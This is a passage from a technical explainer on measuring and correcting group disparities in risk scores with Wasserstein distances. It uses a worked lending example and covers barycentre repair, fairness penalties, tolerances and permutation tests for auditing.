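| Square roots | 0.217 | 0.053 |
| Squares | 0.275 | −0.119 |
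| Log-odds | 1.49 | 0 |
| Every score moved 99% of the way to 0.5 | 0.00275 | 0 |
| Rank among all eight applicants | 0.25 | 0 |

Taking square roots compresses the upper part of the scale, where B leads, and stretches the part below 0.25. The gaps between the groups at the top two ranks shrink from 0.25 and 0.30 to 0.15 and 0.17. Rescaling also changes which group has the higher average score. The averages are equal on the original scores, but A's is higher after taking square roots and B's is higher after squaring.

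Strong demographic parity doesn't depend on the scale, because two groups with identical score distributions still have identical distributions after rescaling. The size of a departure from parity does depend on the scale, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a limit on W1. The last rescaling in the table, which moves the scores almost all the way to 0.5, would let a lender report a distance of less than 0.003 without changing any decision at that cut-off. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* warns that a company could hide bias more subtly, by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are close and shrinking the parts where they are far apart.

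The remedy proposed there is to replace each score with its rank in the whole population before computing W1. This is equivalent to drawing the cut-off from the scores people actually have, instead of uniformly from 0 to 1. Among the eight applicants, A's members rank third to sixth and B's rank first, second, seventh and eighth. Dividing the ranks by eight gives a W1 of 0.25, which stays the same under any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order.

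Ranks discard the size of score differences. If every score in one group is below every score in another, W1 between their ranks is 0.5, whether the groups are 0.02 or 0.9 apart. Rank distance may be the right measure for a bank that only sorts applicants, but it is no use for setting interest rates. Ranks also depend on who else applies. If eight people from another group joined the pool, all scoring 0.95, the rank distance between A and B would halve to 0.125, although no score in either group had changed.

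The choice of scale can affect which problem an auditor finds. On the Adult data, the same paper compared men's and women's scores from a logistic regression.

| Gap between men and women | Cut-offs weighted equally | Cut-offs weighted by the people who score there |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 16.1 points | 10.7 points |
| False positive rate | 11.8 points | 16.4 points |

Women had lower rates than men at every cut-off. The gap was larger among people who earn more than $50,000 when all cut-offs had equal weight, but larger among people who do not (the false positive gap) when cut-offs were weighted by rank. Most people in the data have low scores, so ranking gives more weight to low cut-offs. Which gap was larger also depended on the weighting for a logistic regression trained without sex as an input, but not for XGBoost, a more flexible method, where the false positive gap was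 larger under both weightings.

Another remedy is to measure the distance in units that mean something to the people affected. Suppose the bank sets the interest rate at 15% minus ten percentage points times the score. Approved applicants then pay 9.5% and 9% in group A, and 7% and 6% in group B. W1 between these interest rates is 2.75 percentage points, or $275 a year on a $10,000 loan. Rescaling the scores can't change this figure unless the bank also changes the rates it charges.

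The drawback is that the auditor must know how the bank uses the scores and measure a separate distance for each use. If the bank only approves or rejects applicants, the distance is measured on those decisions, and W1 equals the gap in selection rates. An auditor who doesn't know how the scores are used could instead require them to be calibrated probabilities, which would rule out taking square roots of the scores. But then W1 could not fall below the difference in base rates.

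### Disagreement among the rates

Rate metrics also contradict one another, and two studies from 2026 tried to measure how often. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* tested face recognition models, which score how similar two photographs are and accept them as the same person if the score is above a cut-off. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection without demographic labels, so the study divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names. It measured each group's accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate.

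The study then combined the results into a Fairness Disagreement Index. For each pair of metrics, the index adds the average difference between the groups' values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the average difference between the groups' rankings, with equal weight. It then averages over all pairs, so zero means complete agreement. In the study, values above 1 count as substantial disagreement. Over five cut-offs, the index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet, a widely used model, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another model, ArcFace.

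This is weak evidence, because the index may be mostly an artefact. In the study's table of results by group, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy and both error rates. But the published formula doesn't adjust for the fact that high accuracy is good while high error rates are bad. Applied to that table, the published formula gives 0.91, but it gives 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate. The study left the Wasserstein distance out of the index because its scale differs from that of the error rates.

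*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) provides better evidence. Narla trained up to three standard models on each of eight tasks, including predicting reoffending, income, loan defaults and exam results, which gave 21 combinations of model and task. Two of the tasks use the same law school data, so there are only seven independent sources. Narla then applied a Fairlearn tool that gives each group its own cut-offs, once to equalise selection rates and once to equalise error rates.

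Before any correction, the metrics mostly agreed. Narla treats a gap in selection rates below 0.1 as acceptable. If we apply the same limit to the larger of the two gaps in error rates, both metrics lead to the same conclusion for all 21 models. The sizes of the gaps differ more. For example, a gradient boosting model of farm loans had a gap of 0.009 in selection rates and 0.073 in error rates.

The clearest contradictions are between the difference and the ratio of the same selection rates. In a gradient boosting model of consumer loan defaults, the rates for income groups differed by only 0.024, which is nearly fair by the usual convention. Yet the model predicted default 2.78 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Rates of about 3.75% and 1.35% would fit both figures. The ratio also depends on which decision the auditor counts. At those rates, the model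 would leave 96.25% of the poorest quarter and 98.65% of the richest unflagged, a ratio of 0.98.

On farm loans, the ratio and the absolute gap lead to opposite conclusions about whether the correction worked. The ratio between partnerships and corporations went from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity, but the largest gap between any two types of business rose from 0.009 to 0.031. The correction had raised the predicted default rate from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type, although only 5% of the loans defaulted. At these higher rates, the absolute gap can be larger even when the ratio is near 1. W1 between the decisions would also show that the correction increased the disparity.

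Across all the tasks, equalising selection rates reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that began with a gap above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 that began below 0.05. Some of the failures came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and every reported gap had one of these two groups at one end. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, equalising selection rates reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations.

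Narla also points out that correction can work well for one criterion and barely help on another. For one model of exam results, a correction meant to equalise error rates cut the gap in those rates by 64%, but one meant to equalise selection rates cut the selection gap by only 9%. These figures come from two separately corrected versions of the model, so they show that one criterion was easier to meet than the other, but not how meeting one affects the other.

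Reporting more metrics helps only up to a point. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of criteria the groups satisfy, there is another they violate. The criteria in this theorem compare the groups' averages of some function of the data, such as an indicator of whether the score exceeds 0.5. A W1 of zero means that the groups' averages are equal for every such function of the score, but not necessarily for functions that involve outcomes, so G and H can have identical scores and unequal errors. On the COMPAS data, however, satisfying two criteria chosen to capture as much variation as possible left a difference too small to measure, though neither criterion was one of the familiar rates.

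The table compares the numerical cases, all at a cut-off of 0.5 or its equivalent.

| Case | Rates | W1 | Reason for the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | All equal | 0.275 | The rates ignore how far scores are from the cut-off |
| One group at 0.49, the other at 0.51 | Selection rates of 0% and 100% | 0.02 | All the scores are next to the cut-off |
| G and H, scored by rank | Equal selection rates; true positive rates of 83% and 100%; false positive rates of 0% and 17%; predictive values of 100% and 80% | 0 | W1 ignores outcomes, and the base rates differ |
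| G and H, calibrated scores | Equal selection rates; true positive rates of 75% and 87.5%; false positive rates of 12.5% and 25%; predictive values of 90% and 70% | 0.2 | Calibration keeps W1 at or above the difference in base rates |
| A and B, square roots of the scores | All equal, as before | 0.217 | W1 depends on the scale, and the rates do not |

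## How is the distance used to correct a model, and what does it cost?

A developer can bring the groups' score distributions together by training the model as usual and adjusting its scores afterwards, or by adding the distance to the quantity that training minimises. Adjusting the scores afterwards is easier to follow, and for squared error mathematicians have proved which adjustment is best.

### Repair by rank

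The adjustment takes three steps for each person:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the score at that rank in every group.
3. Average those scores, weighting each group by its share of the population.

The result is the score at the person's rank in the W2 barycentre. For a person in group s with score x,

new score = sum over groups t of (share of group t) × Q_t(F_s(x))

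Groups A and B are the same size, so each new score is the midpoint between two partners.

| Ranks | Old score in A | Old score in B | New score in both | Change for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Selection rates are now equal at every cut-off, and nobody has moved ahead of another member of their own group. At a cut-off of 0.5, no decision changes. At 0.3, the bank lends to three people in each group, so one defaulter in A loses a loan and one defaulter in B gains one. At 0.7, it lends to one person in each group, so one repayer in A gains a loan and one repayer in B loses one.

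The average squared change is 0.019, the product of the two groups' shares and the squared W2 distance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.07625).

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently proved that no other rule satisfying strong demographic parity has a smaller squared error. Compared with the best unconstrained prediction, the extra error is

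cost of parity = sum over groups of (share of group) × W2(group's scores, barycentre)²

With two groups, this simplifies to the product of their shares and W2 squared.

The theorem assumes that the original score is the best possible prediction, meaning the average outcome among people with the same characteristics in the same group. It also assumes that the rule is allowed to use each person's group, and that the scores are spread out smoothly enough that no two people tie. COMPAS fails this last condition because it has only ten levels, and everyone at the same level has the same rank. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to every score, so two people with the same original score can receive different new ones.

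The first condition fails in the loan example. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the repair lowers the mean squared error of the scores from 0.103 to 0.084, because A's original scores were too close to 0.5. A's error falls from 0.181 to 0.084, while B's rises from 0.025 to 0.084.

Suppose the calibrated scores of groups G and H from the previous section are the best available. Half of G scores 0.9 and half 0.3, while half of H scores 0.7 and half 0.1. The repair gives the upper half of both groups 0.8 and the lower half 0.2. The mean squared error rises from 0.15 to 0.16, and this increase of 0.01 equals 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2², as the theorem predicts. The new scores are no longer calibrated, since 90% of the people in G with a score of 0.8 repay, compared with 70% in H. The best possible predictions are always calibrated, so W2 between the two groups' score distributions is at least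 the difference in their base rates. Exact parity between two groups therefore raises the mean squared error by at least the product of their population shares and the square of that difference.

A developer has only a model's estimates of the best possible predictions. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that applying the same steps to any model's scores gives the closest version of that model that satisfies parity. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) shows that adjusting a model after training can achieve the best accuracy that any method satisfying parity can guarantee.

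The adjustment needs a sample of people from each group but not their outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues use half of each sample to estimate ranks and the other half to look up scores. They prove that, whatever the original model, the largest gap in selection rates at any cut-off is then at most 6/√(n + 1) on average, where n is the size of the smaller group's sample. With 10,000 people in that sample, the limit is 6 percentage points.

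They tested the method on five datasets. The table gives their results for random forests, averaged over 30 random splits of the data.

| Prediction | Groups | Largest gap at any cut-off, before | After | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of US communities | by share of Black residents | 45 points | 8 points | 65% |
| Law students' grades | white and non-white | 11 points | 2 points | 39% |
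| Grades in a US survey of young people | by race | 55 points | 3 points | 27% |
| Final grades at two Portuguese schools | by gender | 45 points | 2 points | 16% |
| First-semester university grades | by gender | 10 points | 1 point | 14% |

Chzhen and colleagues stress that the error grew by a smaller percentage than the gap shrank, but percentage changes in error and disparity aren't directly comparable. Enforcing parity also probably doesn't account for all of the added error. The law students' scores were similar to begin with, so aligning them should have added little error, yet it rose by 39%. Some of that increase likely comes from estimating ranks in a finite sample, and some from how the researchers chose model settings, since they shortlisted settings with similar accuracy and took the one with the smallest gap.

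### A penalty during training

The alternative is to penalise the distance during training. Jiang and colleagues trained logistic regression to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and the W1 distances between each group's scores and the groups' barycentre. At each training step, the algorithm matches each group's scores with the barycentre's by rank, then adjusts the model to improve predictions and bring the matched scores closer together. Sorting makes this fast, and a step takes about 0.02 seconds on average.

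The penalty almost eliminated the gaps between groups, as an earlier section described. The error rates show how much accuracy the model lost as a result. The table also includes Jiang and colleagues' version of repair by rank, which uses the W1 barycentre. The pairwise gap is the earlier measure summed over pairs of groups.

| Method | Adult: errors at 0.5 | Adult: pairwise gap | Communities & Crime: errors at 0.5 | Communities & Crime: pairwise gap |
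|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.2% | 0.806 | 11.6% | 7.649 |
| Penalty | 19.9% | 0.044 | 31.3% | 0.039 |
| Penalty, group not an input | 23.0% | 0.023 | 31.3% | 0.051 |
| Repair by rank | 17.4% | 0.042 | 32.1% | 0.680 |

On Adult, repair by rank reached about the same gap as the penalty with fewer errors at a cut-off of 0.5, though it made slightly more errors when averaged over all cut-offs. On Communities & Crime, the penalised models had no gap in selection rates at 0.5, but they were wrong 31.3% of the time. A community counts as high-crime if its rate is above the 70th percentile, so a model that called every community low-crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The penalised models had therefore almost certainly given every community the same label. A model that gives everybody the same score satisfies strong demographic parity perfectly, even though it is useless.

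Medina-Olivares and colleagues applied the same idea to lending in 2026. Their model, findr, adds a neural network to a logistic regression and keeps the two parts separate, so that a lender can still read the regression's coefficients. The training objective is

prediction error + λ × distance

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The main results use the distance between the two groups' defaulters plus the distance between their repayers, which corresponds to equalized odds at every cut-off. The groups are borrowers aged 25 or under and older ones, in eight public datasets of between 1,000 and 233,154 people. The researchers trained every model ten times for each value of λ.

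They measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered findr's AUC by 0.005 or less on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, a set of vehicle loans, it fell from 0.641 to 0.611. The AUC of an ordinary neural network trained on the same loans fell from 0.638 to exactly 0.500 in every run, so the network had stopped distinguishing between borrowers. Raising λ to 1 lowered findr's AUC to 0.513 on the vehicle loans and from 0.774 to 0.665 on credit card data from Taiwan.

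The effect of the correction on accuracy can also depend on how the analyst measures error. In PAKDD 2010, a dataset of 50,000 credit applicants, the distance between the age groups was only about 0.025 before correction. Reducing it to nearly zero caused one of the largest increases in log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but improved the mean squared error.

A stronger penalty can also make the model harder to explain. In a simulation with nonlinear effects, Medina-Olivares and colleagues checked how often the full model's output moved in the opposite direction from what a coefficient suggested. For the worst-affected variable, this happened for 4% of people when there was no penalty and 42% when λ was 1.

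The same weight λ can barely affect one model and ruin another. Because λ does not limit the distance, the developer learns the resulting distance only after training.

### A tolerance instead of exact parity

Wang and colleagues let the developer choose a tolerance ε. Their method then finds the most accurate predictions for which the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups is at most ε. A tolerance of zero gives exact parity, and one at least as large as the largest original distance between any two groups changes nothing.

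For two groups and squared error, the best solution keeps the weighted average of the two groups' scores at each rank and only narrows the gap between them. Changing the average would add error without bringing the groups closer. How the solution narrows the gap depends on which distance the tolerance applies to.

- **W1, soft-thresholding:** subtract the same amount from the gap at every rank, and set the gap to zero wherever it was smaller than that amount. The amount is the one that brings the average gap down to ε.
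- **W2, shrinkage:** multiply every gap by ε/W2, so that all of them shrink in the same proportion.
- **W-infinity, clipping:** cut every gap larger than ε down to ε, and leave the others unchanged.

The imaginary groups C and D illustrate the difference. Their scores are equal at the first eight of ten ranks, and D's score is higher by 0.25 at the ninth and by 0.05 at the tenth. Suppose the tolerance is half the original distance in each case.

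| Tolerance | Gap at ninth rank | Gap at tenth rank | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| W1 at most 0.015 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.00031 |
| W2 at most 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.00041 |
| W-infinity at most 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.00039 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0 | 0.00163 |

Soft-thresholding removes the small gap completely and leaves most of the large one, while clipping does the opposite. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, where the groups differed mainly among high scorers, clipping left about 62% of the ranks unchanged.

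Under the W2 rule, the cost is the product of the group shares and (W2 − ε)², so halving the distance has a quarter of the cost of eliminating it. Wang and colleagues found almost exactly this when they simulated two groups of equal size.

They also predicted the incomes of 207,019 Californian adults from the 2018 American Community Survey, using age, education, occupation, working hours and five other variables. Race was not an input, but the adjustment used it to compare white and non-white people. Before the adjustment, W1 between the groups' predictions was 0.187 on a logarithmic scale, so the predicted incomes of people of equal rank within their groups differed by about 20%. The model's R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that it explained, was 0.5817.

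Adjusting for exact parity removed more than 90% of the gap in the test set and lowered R-squared by 0.0078. A tolerance of about half the original distance halved the gap and recovered about 61% of that loss, compared with the 73% that the W2 formula predicts. Part of the shortfall comes from estimating people's ranks, which lowers accuracy somewhat even when the tolerance is loose. With a tolerance just below the original distance, R-squared was 0.0008 lower than for the unadjusted model.

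W1 and W2 gave nearly identical results in California. The two distances were almost the same before the adjustment (0.187 and 0.190), so the gap must have been similar at most ranks. In that case, the two rules make much the same adjustment.

When white, Black and Asian people were treated as three separate groups, the largest gap at every tolerance was between Black and Asian people, although white people made up about three quarters of the sample. An auditor who compared each group only with white people would have missed it. Requiring exact parity lowered R-squared by 0.0099 here but removed only 71% of the largest gap in the test data.

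These results come from one survey and one random split of it, and the loss of accuracy may be far larger on other data. In a simulated yes-or-no prediction, exact parity reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 70.2%. A tolerance that removed 35% of the gap reduced accuracy to 74.6%.

### Who is moved

The smaller group moves further. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants are like A and 10% are like B. In the W2 barycentre, A's members move a tenth of the way towards their partners and B's members move nine tenths of the way. The W1 barycentre is A's distribution, so A's members don't move.

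| Target | Average change in A | Average change in B | Decisions changed at a random cut-off | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 barycentre | 0.0275 | 0.2475 | 4.95% | 0.0069 |
| W1 barycentre | 0 | 0.275 | 2.75% | 0.0076 |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the W1 barycentre changes the fewest decisions when the cut-off is random, and they chose it for that reason. In this example it does so by changing only decisions about the minority.

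A person whose prediction moves a long way can gain from the change. In a salary example from Chzhen and colleagues, a minority candidate would earn $40,000 on the current market and a majority candidate of the same rank would earn $50,000. If 90% of people are in the majority group, the rule sets both salaries at $49,000, so the minority candidate gains $9,000 and the majority candidate loses $1,000. The total wage bill stays the same if the workforce has the same 90/10 mix.

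But the minority also bears most of the loss of accuracy. If the original scores of A and B were the best possible predictions, the W2 repair would raise the mean squared error by 0.062 for B and by 0.0008 for A. B would account for 90% of the total increase in squared error while making up 10% of the applicants. For any two groups, each group's share of the increase equals the other group's share of the population.

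A tolerance does not remove this imbalance. Wang and colleagues simulated three groups that made up about 20%, 29% and 51% of the sample used to fit the adjustment. The smallest group scored lowest and the largest scored highest. With the tolerance set at half the original distance, the smallest group's scores moved by 1.58, almost three times as far as the largest group's, which moved by 0.54. The middle group's distances to the other two were already below the limit.

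In all these examples, some people's scores fall. The dispute over parity is partly about whether a fairness rule should ever lower anyone's score.

### Repairing only some of the scores

A bank that knows which scores matter can leave the rest alone. The method in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* matches the groups only at chosen cut-offs, and fixes in advance what share of each group must fall below each one. It restricts scores to a grid of possible values. Each person then gets the value that minimises the squared distance from their original score, weighted by their group's share of the population, plus a penalty for every cut-off that the value does not exceed. The penalties differ between groups, can be negative, and are set so that the required share of each group ends up below each cut-off. This moves people near a cut-off across it and leaves others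 roughly where they were.

Suppose the bank wants A and B to have equal selection rates at a threshold of 0.7. It also has to choose the common rate.

| Share of each group above 0.7 | Scores that change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A's 0.55 and 0.60 rise to just above 0.70 | 0.0041 |
| 25% | A's 0.60 rises to just above 0.70, and B's 0.80 falls to 0.70 | 0.0025 |
| 0% | B's 0.80 and 0.90 fall to 0.70 | 0.0063 |

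The 25% rate changes the scores least, but a rate of 50% would approve all four repayers and no defaulters. The squared change is a poor guide to the best rate here because it measures only the distance from the original scores, which were too low for A's repayers.

*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires the groups' score distributions to match only above a threshold, with the same share of each group below it. Above the threshold, the method averages the groups' scores rank by rank, as in full repair. People placed below it keep their original scores, capped at the threshold. This would suit a bank that uses scores to set interest rates for the people it approves. With a threshold of 0.5, the repayers in both A and B would get scores of 0.675 and 0.75, and the defaulters would keep their original scores.

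The next table compares these partial repairs with full repair and with halving the distance under the W2 rule. The last three columns give the gap in selection rates between A and B, in percentage points.

| Repair | Average squared change | W1 afterwards | Gap at 0.3 | Gap at 0.7 | Gap at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.275 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Distance halved | 0.0048 | 0.1375 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
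| Equal rates at 0.7, with 25% selected | 0.0025 | 0.225 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Equal distributions above 0.5 | 0.0095 | 0.1375 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | 0.019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the Wasserstein distance leaves the gaps at 0.3 and 0.7 unchanged. Equalising the rates at 0.7 costs about half as much and closes the gap there, but reduces the distance by less than a fifth. A bank with a fixed cut-off of 0.7 would get more from equalising the rates at that cut-off. A bank that expected its cut-off to change would need the threshold method or full repair.

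Each cut-off added to the list can make the model less accurate, and a finer grid of scores requires more data. The guarantee in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* is useful only if the sample is much larger than the square of the number of grid values, so a grid of 100 values requires data from far more than 10,000 people.

### Which methods need to know a person's group

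Repair by rank, the tolerance rules and both partial repairs require knowing each new applicant's group. The method that matches groups at a list of cut-offs uses the group to set the applicant's weight and charges, and the others use it to find the applicant's rank within the group. A lender cannot apply any of these methods if it cannot collect this information or the law forbids using it.

Penalties avoid this problem in findr and in one version of Jiang and colleagues' method, where the group label enters only the penalty and the finished model scores people without it. Such a model cannot raise or lower a whole group's scores, so it has to rely less on characteristics that differ between the groups. In one of Medina-Olivares and colleagues' simulations, a stronger penalty shrank the coefficient of a variable that was higher on average in one group towards zero, while changing the other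 coefficients relatively little. Shrinking a coefficient can reorder people within a group, which repair by rank never does.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, leaving out the label raised the average error over all cut-offs from 20.8% to 23.3% on Adult. On Bank Marketing, it lowered the error from 15.1% to 13.1% and also narrowed the gap between groups.

*Demographic Parity in Regression and Classification Within the Unawareness Framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2026) extends the barycentre results to rules that cannot use the label. It shows that the most accurate such rule satisfying exact parity still solves a barycentre problem, but with different transport costs. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) covers approximate parity, both with and without the label.

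Taturyan, Chzhen and Hebiri (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, adjust a trained model without being given each person's group, which they predict from the person's other characteristics. Applicants never have to state their group, but the predicted group still affects their score.

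## How reliably can the distance be estimated and tested?

An auditor usually has scores for a sample of people and wants to draw conclusions about everyone the model will score. The Wasserstein distance between two groups tends to be larger in the sample than in that whole population.

### Distance from chance alone

Suppose two groups have identical score distributions, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an auditor draws 100 people from each. The two lists of scores won't match exactly, so people of equal rank will have slightly different scores and W1 will be positive. With n people in each group, its average over many such samples is

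average W1 from chance ≈ 0.44/√n

The formula follows from treating W1 as the average absolute gap in selection rates across all cut-offs. At a cut-off t, the gap between the two samples' selection rates averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2t(1 − t)/n). If the gap is normally distributed, its average absolute size is 0.80 times its standard deviation. The average of √(t(1 − t)) over all cut-offs is π/8, so the expected distance is 0.80 × √2 × π/8 ÷ √n, or about 0.44/√n.

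| People in each group | Average W1 | Average gap in selection rates at 0.5, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.081 | 10.3 points |
| 100 | 0.044 | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.6 points |

The gap in selection rates is noisier than W1 here, but it can be positive or negative, so errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If the auditor repeats the audit ten times with 100 people per group, the average signed gap will probably be close to zero. About 6% of such samples will have exactly equal selection rates, whereas W1 is zero only if the two lists of scores are identical. Because W1 can't be negative, its average over the ten audits will still be about 0.044. Pooling the ten samples before computing W1 reduces this to about 0.014.

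For groups of sizes n and m with the same distribution, the estimated distance averages about 0.31 × √(1/n + 1/m), which depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Compared with a group of 10,000, a group of 100 has an average estimated distance of 0.031, and a group of 30 has one of 0.057. An auditor who measures each racial group's distance from the largest one will therefore tend to find the smallest groups furthest away, even if the model's scores have the same distribution in every group.

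Distances from audits of different sizes aren't directly comparable. If a lender reports a distance of 0.05 from a sample of 100 people per group and 0.02 a year later from 1,000 per group, the model may not have changed. To compare the two years, the auditor can draw many random subsets of 100 people per group from the later sample, compute the distance between the groups in each subset, and average the results.

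Subtracting 0.44/√n from the result can overcorrect, because chance adds less distance on average when the scores cover a narrower range. It adds almost none when the groups really differ and one is well ahead at almost every cut-off. W1 in the sample is then just the difference between two sample means, which is as likely to be too low as too high.

### A permutation test

An auditor can use a permutation test to estimate how large a distance would arise by chance in their own data, without assuming a particular shape for the distributions.

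1. Compute W1 between the two groups.
2. Put everyone's scores in one list and assign the group labels at random, keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Compute W1 between the two random groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the random distances that are at least as large as the real one. Add 1 to this count, and divide by the number of repetitions plus 1. The result is the p-value.

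A p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for concluding that the groups' distributions differ.

There are only 70 ways to choose which four of the eight loan applicants belong to group A, so we can check them all instead of sampling. W1 ranges from 0.075 to 0.425, with an average of 0.194. It is never zero, whereas selection rates at a cut-off of 0.5 are exactly equal in 36 of the 70 cases. In 14 cases, W1 is at least 0.275, the distance between the real groups, so the p-value is 14/70, or 0.20. With only eight people, even a distance as large as 0.275 could be due to chance.

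If ten applicants had each of these scores, making 40 per group, W1 would still be 0.275, but randomly reassigning the group labels would give an average distance of only about 0.06. The 0.275 would then be strong evidence of a difference between the groups.

In very large samples, even a tiny distance can be statistically significant. With 10,000 people per group, a distance of 0.02 is far outside the range expected by chance, but it may be too small to matter, so the auditor should report the distance alongside the p-value.

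The same procedure works for distances between people with the same outcome. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the repayers and, separately, among the defaulters. To compare people with the same income, the auditor shuffles the labels within each income level.

### Confidence intervals and limits

A permutation test can show that two populations differ, but not how far apart they are. For that, del Barrio and colleagues proved a central limit theorem, a result saying that sampling errors follow a normal curve when samples are large. It applies to the transport cost, which is the distance Wp raised to the power p, for any p above 1. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true cost is

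sample cost ± 1.96 × σ × √((n + m)/(n × m))

where σ comes from a formula applied to the same two samples.

The theorem has two conditions that matter in fairness audits. First, each group's scores must have no gaps in their range. Group B breaks this condition because nobody in it scores between 0.20 and 0.80, and COMPAS breaks it because its scores have only ten levels. Second, the two populations must differ. If they are identical, which is what a lender would most like to show, σ is zero and the normal curve does not describe the errors, so the interval is unreliable.

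Del Barrio and colleagues also prove that the average sample cost is never below the true cost, which is the upward bias described earlier. They give conditions under which this bias becomes negligible compared with the random error, mainly that the distributions are smooth enough. They leave open how far these conditions can be weakened.

They then use the theorem for a test that reverses the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary test, the auditor assumes that the groups are alike and looks for evidence against it. A lender with a small sample will usually pass, because small samples rarely provide much evidence of anything. In the reversed test, the auditor chooses a limit Δ, assumes that the distance is at least Δ, and passes the model only if

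sample cost < Δ^p − 1.645 × σ × √((n + m)/(n × m))

The last term is larger for small samples, so a lender with little data finds it harder to pass.

Del Barrio and colleagues simulated this test with two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different means. They set the limit at 1, and a model exactly at that limit should wrongly pass 5% of the time. The table shows how often the simulated models passed when the test used W2.

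| People in each group | True distance 1.0 | True distance 0.9 | True distance 0.7 | True distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.4% | 16.7% | 51.3% | 83.9% |
| 200 | 5.9% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 5.1% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 people per group, the test passes slightly too many models whose true distance is at the limit. With 1,000 per group, it still fails about a quarter of the models whose true distance is 10% below the limit. A lender therefore needs either a distance well under the limit or several thousand people to pass reliably. The results for W1 were similar, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

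The user chooses Δ. One option is to derive it from a rate. On the Adult data, for example, a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 corresponded to a squared W2 of 0.00225. That limit is demanding for a small audit. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two groups of n people drawn from the same distribution have an average squared W2 of 1/(3(n + 1)) by chance alone, which exceeds the limit when n is below about 150.

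Han and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their W1 estimate falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of people sampled. For total variation, which they estimate by smoothing the scores into a density curve, it falls in proportion to N^(−4/5). Cutting the mean squared error to a hundredth thus takes 100 times as many people for W1 and about 316 times as many for total variation. The theorem leaves out the constants, so an auditor can't use it to work out how many people to sample.

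In simulations of two pairs of groups with different average scores, W1 had the smallest error relative to its true value. Mutual information, which measures how much a score helps in guessing a person's group, had the largest. Relative error is undefined when the true distance is zero, so the simulations don't cover identical groups.

Some companies have too many scores to store easily. *Sublinear Algorithms for Wasserstein and Total Variation Distances* (2025) estimates W1 from a stream of data without keeping every score, and applies the method to men's and women's predicted incomes in American Community Survey data. The method first groups the scores into buckets. This rounding reduces accuracy only slightly, because moving every score to the middle of its bucket changes W1 by at most the bucket's width.

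### Two other uses of the same distance

Researchers also use the Wasserstein distance in fairness tests that don't measure how far apart two groups' scores are, and the similar names can cause confusion.

| Use | What the distance lies between | Result | Result for groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between groups | One group's scores and another's | Zero if the distributions are identical | 0.275 |
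| Projection test | The observed data and the nearest data on which the model would be fair | Zero if the model already meets the chosen criterion | 0, if the criterion is equal mean scores |
| Worst-case audit | The observed data and other populations the model might meet | The largest rate gap in any population within a chosen distance | 50 points, if scores can move by 0.019 on average |

The last two results assume that only a person's score can change, and the worst-case audit uses selection rates at a cut-off of 0.5.

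### The nearest data on which the model would be fair

A projection test keeps the model fixed and changes the data about people. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) presents one for logistic regression. Applied to lending, its main criterion would require people who repay their loans to have the same average score in both groups. This is a looser version of equal opportunity that needs no cut-off score.

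1. Take a sample of N people with known characteristics, groups and outcomes.
2. Imagine changing people's characteristics, such as income or debt, but not their group or outcome. Find the smallest average squared change that would make the repayers' average scores equal. Call it R.
3. Multiply R by N.
4. Conclude that the model is unfair if the result exceeds 3.84 × θ, where θ is a number estimated from the sample.

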